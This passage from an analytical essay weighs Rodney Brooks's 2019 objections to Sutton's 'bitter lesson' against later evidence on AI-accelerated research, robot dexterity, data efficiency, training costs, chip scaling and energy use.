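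Reinforcement learning changed the human work again. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for the AI labs, for instance to teach an AI to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. One supplier, Mercor, said in October 2025 that it was paying over 30,000 contractors a total of more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year.

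On this evidence, Brooks is right that the work moved. People who might once have written rules wrote examples instead, and later exercises and marking schemes. The new work is different, though, because a person who writes a marking scheme for a spreadsheet task describes a good result and leaves the method to the model. That is much closer to what Sutton recommends than coding the method by hand. Patel argued that all this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if laboratories still need to teach each skill in advance, models are not yet close to learning as people do.

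### When AI does the design work

Brooks argued in 2019 that AI's successes depended on human ingenuity, but he did not consider what would follow if AI supplied some of that ingenuity. In a blog post, Peike Li suggests that human knowledge "keeps moving upstream" while machines take over the layers below. Li writes that scale has already replaced hand-designed features and that reinforcement learning is automating part of setting objectives, but that designing architectures cannot yet be automated.

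The best evidence on how fast this is changing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, staffing and computing records and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. If the contributions add, the models would be improving at about 1.2 times their earlier pace without that help.

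The uncertainty is large. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis included other laboratories' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible readings.

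Even a true doubling would not show how much of the design AI does, because a researcher also works faster when code takes an hour to write instead of a day. But it would still mean that the amount of human ingenuity behind each advance is no longer fixed, though Brooks's argument tends to assume it is. A defender of Brooks could answer that these models learned to design from human papers and code, so the ingenuity is still indirectly human. That is true, but by the same reasoning a human engineer's ideas belong to the engineer's teachers, and at some point tracing the credit back stops being useful.

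### Robot hands

The humanoid companies Figure and Tesla plan to teach robots manual skills from video of people at work, which Tesla's workers record with five cameras fitted to helmets and backpacks. Brooks expects this to fail because the video leaves out most of what the hands are doing, and he supports this prediction with his argument about front ends. Speech, pictures and text all reached the learning systems in forms that people had already developed for sending them across distance and time, but there is no established way to record, store or play back what a hand feels.

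Brooks reports that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. Brooks also doubts the companies are trying to learn the right thing. They train a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to the robot's current action. He thinks people often follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

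The film is weaker evidence than it looks. As one reader commented under the essay, a person who has learned a task with one sense will struggle if they suddenly lose it, but a machine could learn the same task from other inputs. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who holds down a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands, and that without touch nobody could find the right object in a pocket they can't see into. The best objection came from a third reader, who noted that people once said a machine could not master language from text alone, because words refer to things it has never experienced. Brooks admits in the essay that language models surprised him on this point. But the same reader pointed out that language models had the whole internet to learn from, while no comparable source of data exists for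 learning to use hands.

Vedder agrees about the shortage but disagrees about its consequences. He writes that robot learning is "falling to The Bitter Lesson" and will follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. His main evidence is GPT-6 Astra, a general model released by OpenAI on 3 September 2026 that can control robots in basic tasks it has not practised. He says that OpenAI trained it partly on first-person video and recordings of people operating robots by remote control. If so, the model learned partly from human demonstrations, but no one had to program the movements. Vedder still sees work left for researchers, because robots trained by imitation are unreliable and people cannot keep correcting them for every new task.

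Unlike earlier language models, Astra specifies the gripper's positions itself. Older systems either broke a job into steps for other software to carry out or needed extra training on robot demonstrations (130,000 of them for Google's RT-2 in 2023), as Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Designers' help mattered a great deal when models from before Astra wrote control code for robots. In tests described in The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly unless people supplied ready-made functions or the models could debug their code and build up their own library.

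Human design work could make Astra perform worse. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested several ways of controlling a two-armed robot. On the harder object-selection test, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it controlled the robot directly, compared with 30% for a conventional hand-built control system. When Astra had to choose from a menu of predefined motions, it succeeded only 25% of the time, even though the test was easier. This is one company's experiment on one robot, but it matches the pattern Sutton describes, and it comes from robotics, Brooks's own field.

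Progress since September has been quick. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report, covers Ember-0, a test in which two-armed robots attempt 16 real tasks 30 times each. Astra's success rate was 19.6%. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2%. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a similar jump across five benchmarks. The share of tasks on which the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, then to 43% by November. Performance on precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress in the year to August, also began to improve sharply. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every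 system designed for robots.

None of this refutes Brooks yet. Cloth is a fairly easy test because a robot can fold it with simple pinching grips and see its progress, as Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson pointed out in a passage Brooks quotes. Fitting objects together precisely is harder. According to another Chinese report, 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), the first Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece only twice. The report does list touch among the model's strengths. If a general model can make good use of touch readings without a front end designed for them, that will weaken Brooks's argument more than success at folding cloth does. A model that reasons between movements is also closer to the planning he asked for than a policy that only reacts.

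But the pauses for reasoning are a serious practical problem. 数智前线 reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision and four hours to put a pen in a holder, at a cost of $55. For comparison, it cites a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load a part. The model was more useful as a supervisor. When it vetted the movements that a specialised robot model proposed, that model's success rate rose from about 6% to 26% with no retraining. Playground calculates that, if progress continues at the rate seen since September, the top system will complete about 90% of the most difficult tasks on a major test with real robots by late 2027, taking minutes and costing roughly $12 per task.

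## Data, computing cost and energy: Brooks's practical objections

Brooks's last three objections are about resources. In 2019 he thought that machine learning used too much data and computation, that slower improvement in chips would make this worse, and that special-purpose hardware was a poor solution. Seven years of figures are now available to check these claims.

### Data

Brooks wrote that a data set could have billions of examples where a person might need only a handful. He gave no source, but the scale is right for the language models of the time. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) lists about 3.5 billion tokens for Google's BERT (2018) and about 8 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). If a token counts as a word, a child who hears 30,000 words a day would need about 730 years to hear GPT-2's training text.

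The gap has since grown. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model on 33 trillion tokens, equivalent to three million years of listening. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower estimate of what children hear, under 100 million words by the age of 13. On that estimate, GPT-2's training text was at least 80 times what a 13-year-old has heard, and that of DeepSeek's model at least 330,000 times.

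These ratios exaggerate how much text a model needs for language alone, because the big models also learn programming, law and much else. In 2023, Warstadt and colleagues ran a competition to train the best model on at most 100 million words. The winners used a refined transformer called LTG-BERT and beat Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, on the competition's tests. That gain came from better human design, as Brooks would expect. But many teams also tried a more humanlike approach, giving the model easy text before hard text, and it mostly failed. Models also seem to learn some things better than others from small data sets. In *Baby Scale* (2026), models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard improved acceptably at grammar as the data grew, but less well at meaning and knowledge of the world.

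Brooks inferred from the gap that "something is missing" from the method. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, may have measured part of it. Frank took parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months, and fitted a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of age:

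odds ∝ (age)^κ

If each hour of listening counts as much as the last, κ is 1, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child knows a given word. Frank's estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2^10.6, or about 1,550, so a child whose odds of knowing a word are one to a thousand at twelve months will more likely than not know it at twenty-four. Small GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had values near 1. Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve, and because they use the words they know to work out new ones.

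This is a statistical fit to what parents reported, and the models were tiny. A large model can often use a new word after one explanation, though only after reading far more than any child hears. One reader commented under Brooks's post that a brain isn't a blank slate at birth, since evolution has been shaping it for hundreds of millions of years. A network starts with random weights, so some of the gap comes from what the brain inherits. Still, Brooks was right about the gap, and it probably means that better learning methods exist. It did not stop progress, because the web supplied the text. Sutton now expects that supply to become a limit too. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that the internet is finite and the world is massively bigger.

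### The price of a leading model

Brooks gave no figure for training costs in 2019. Stanford's AI Index later estimated that RoBERTa Large, a leading language model of that year, cost about $160,000 to train, which a rich university department could have afforded. Fortune (2024) cites an outside estimate of over $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates up to July 2026, puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times its estimate for GPT-4. That GPT-4 estimate is lower than Altman's figure because Poleg counts only energy and the share of the hardware's life used by each run. Using a similar measure, the research institute Epoch AI found that the cost of a leading run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year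 since 2016.

The final training run is now a small part of what a laboratory spends. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including both training and serving customers, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

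Brooks was right that training leading models would move out of reach of universities. Companies produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to the Stanford figures in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, and Epoch AI calculates that five firms held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. Universities can still use such models, however. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year.

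Brooks also wrote that this was "not a sustainable model" for getting further. That claim has been wrong so far, because models kept improving as the price of a leading training run rose more than a thousandfold.

Investors are still willing to pay for AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for data centres. Broadcom or Google guarantees much of this debt, and both companies profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips. Lenders also put up $4.5 billion with no guarantee. These lenders, who are repaid last, wanted 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

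That can't hold forever. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, and in June Epoch AI expected such spending to overtake those companies' operating cash flow within months. If a $500 million training run became 2.4 times as expensive every year, it would cost about $40 billion in five years and $3 trillion in ten. Brooks could therefore still be right about sustainability, but a researcher who acted on his warning in 2019 would have missed at least seven years of progress.

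### How training grew while Moore's law slowed

Brooks's fifth objection combines two trends in chip-making. Moore's law is about how many transistors fit on a chip, and Dennard scaling is about how much power they use. The power a transistor needs for switching is roughly

P ∝ C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it has to move), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers make everything 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage to match. C and V both fall by a factor of 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power halves. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip does more work for the same electricity.

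This stopped around 2006 because transistors at lower voltages leaked too much current when switched off. With V fixed, the fall in C and the rise in f cancel out, so each transistor uses as much power as before, and twice as many produce twice the heat. Brooks's date matches the usual account.

Brooks did not name the computer architects who saw doubling times going from one year to twenty. The most likely source is John Hennessy and David Patterson, whose 2018 Turing lecture included a chart of processor speed. In the chart's fastest period, speed doubled every year and a half. By the end, it was growing about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little over twenty years. The chart supports the twenty-year figure, but it covers general-purpose processors running ordinary programs. Laboratories train networks on chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once, which kept improving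 much faster.

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute for leading models since 2018 into three factors. The factors multiply, so the shares below are calculated using logarithms.

| What grew | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | about a quarter |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | about two-fifths |
| Length of the training run | 1.53 times | about a third |

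Growth of 1.41 times a year means doubling every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law. Together the three factors give growth of about 3.6 times a year, a little below Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.2. If each chip had improved only at the twenty-year rate, the other two factors would still have multiplied compute by about 2.7 a year, or roughly a thousandfold in seven years.

The extra chips and longer runs cost money. Together they multiply to 2.6 a year, close to the 2.4 by which costs grew, so higher spending is already counted in the table and isn't a fourth factor. This fits poorly with Sutton's explanation of the bitter lesson, the falling price of a unit of computation, because most of the recent growth came from companies buying more units. Brooks was too pessimistic about the chips, but he was right that costs would grow.

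One of the three factors, longer training runs, may soon run out. According to Epoch AI, runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and leading models will probably reach that length around 2027. Developers could compensate with more chips, if they can get them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months but that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could take a larger share, but even taking all of it would be a one-time increase to three to five times what they had. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. For now, the tighter limit seems to be the supply of chips and of data centres to run them in. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt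 data centre costs $38 billion before it opens.

### Special-purpose chips

The lock-in Brooks feared in his sixth objection, with a new chip for each new problem, mostly did not happen, because very different networks use the same arithmetic. An ordinary layer multiplies matrices (tables of numbers), and engineers can rewrite a convolution as matrix multiplication too. A chip built for matrix multiplication therefore saves a lot of power without being tied to one kind of network. Google began using its first such chip, the TPU, in 2015, two years before the transformer was published, and later TPUs train and run transformers.

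Etched went further in 2024, announcing a chip that runs only transformers. In February 2026 Taalas announced a chip with the weights of a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits, and offered access to it online. This is more or less the lock-in Brooks feared, though the designers chose it for speed and customers can use many general-purpose chips instead.

Brooks also said that people would have to work out which shortcuts leave the results unchanged, and he was right. *DeepSeek-V4* describes much of this work. DeepSeek's engineers redesigned how the model uses earlier parts of a long text. With a million tokens of text, the larger version needs 27% of the calculation per token that its predecessor needed and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text. The engineers also stored many of the weights as four-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's setup, present chips multiply these no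 faster than eight-bit numbers, but future chips could be a third more efficient at it. People are still fitting networks and hardware to each other, but they do it for one general model rather than for each new problem.

### Energy

Brooks compared 2,500 watts for a self-driving car's computers with 20 watts for a human brain. The brain figure is the standard estimate, about a fifth of what a resting body uses. Brooks gave no source for the car figure, though press reports from 2018 had similar figures for prototypes. The car figure was soon out of date. In April 2019, a month after the post, Tesla presented a driving computer that it said used about 72 watts. That computer assisted a driver who had to stay alert, and driverless cars probably need more. Soumya Sudhakar, Vivienne Sze and Sertac Karaman of MIT assumed 840 watts when they modelled the emissions of a driverless fleet in 2023,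 which is still 42 times the figure for the brain. A car can supply that much power, but a small battery-powered robot can't. Developers met the computing demands of training by buying more chips, which doesn't help a robot that has to carry them. The robot can send the work to a data centre, but then it has to wait for the result.

Data centres now use far more power than anything described in Brooks's post. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state uses at peak demand, or enough for 1.5 billion human brains. It estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent, which it compares to driving 17,000 cars for a year.

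A reader objected under Brooks's post that watts are the wrong measure, because a network trains in days and a person takes years. Total energy is a fairer measure, but the network still uses far more than a brain. At about 0.4 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American average, the emissions from training Grok 4 would correspond to some 180 million kilowatt-hours. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, so the training run took as much energy as some 50,000 brains use in that time. The better defence is that a company can copy a trained model for millions of users, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

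Epoch AI also found that energy made up only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing several leading models, so a laboratory has little financial reason to worry about it, and other people bear most of the harm from the emissions. Memory now accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI, and the same manufacturers supply phones and computers. Demand from AI has made memory scarcer and more expensive, which has pushed up phone prices, even for people who don't use AI. Brooks's demand to count the total cost looks strongest here, since the price of a training run includes neither the harm from emissions nor the higher phone prices.

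Sutton now worries about energy too. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab. The Decoder quotes Oak Lab's long-term goal as an agent with "a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time" on 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the brain. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" in a post quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Oak Lab wants its agents to learn continuously from experience without storing or replaying data, which should reduce the computation they need.

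Javed told Sequoia Capital that the goal is impossible with current technology, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton again cited Moore's law in support. With a doubling every 18 months, ten years bring a hundredfold improvement, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20. The arithmetic is right for ten years, but five years would bring only a tenfold improvement. It also assumes that energy efficiency improves as fast as Sutton's version of Moore's law, which the end of Dennard scaling makes doubtful. If efficiency doubled every two years instead, the 2,000-watt system would still need about 60 watts after ten years, and Oak Lab's algorithms would have to cut that by two-thirds.
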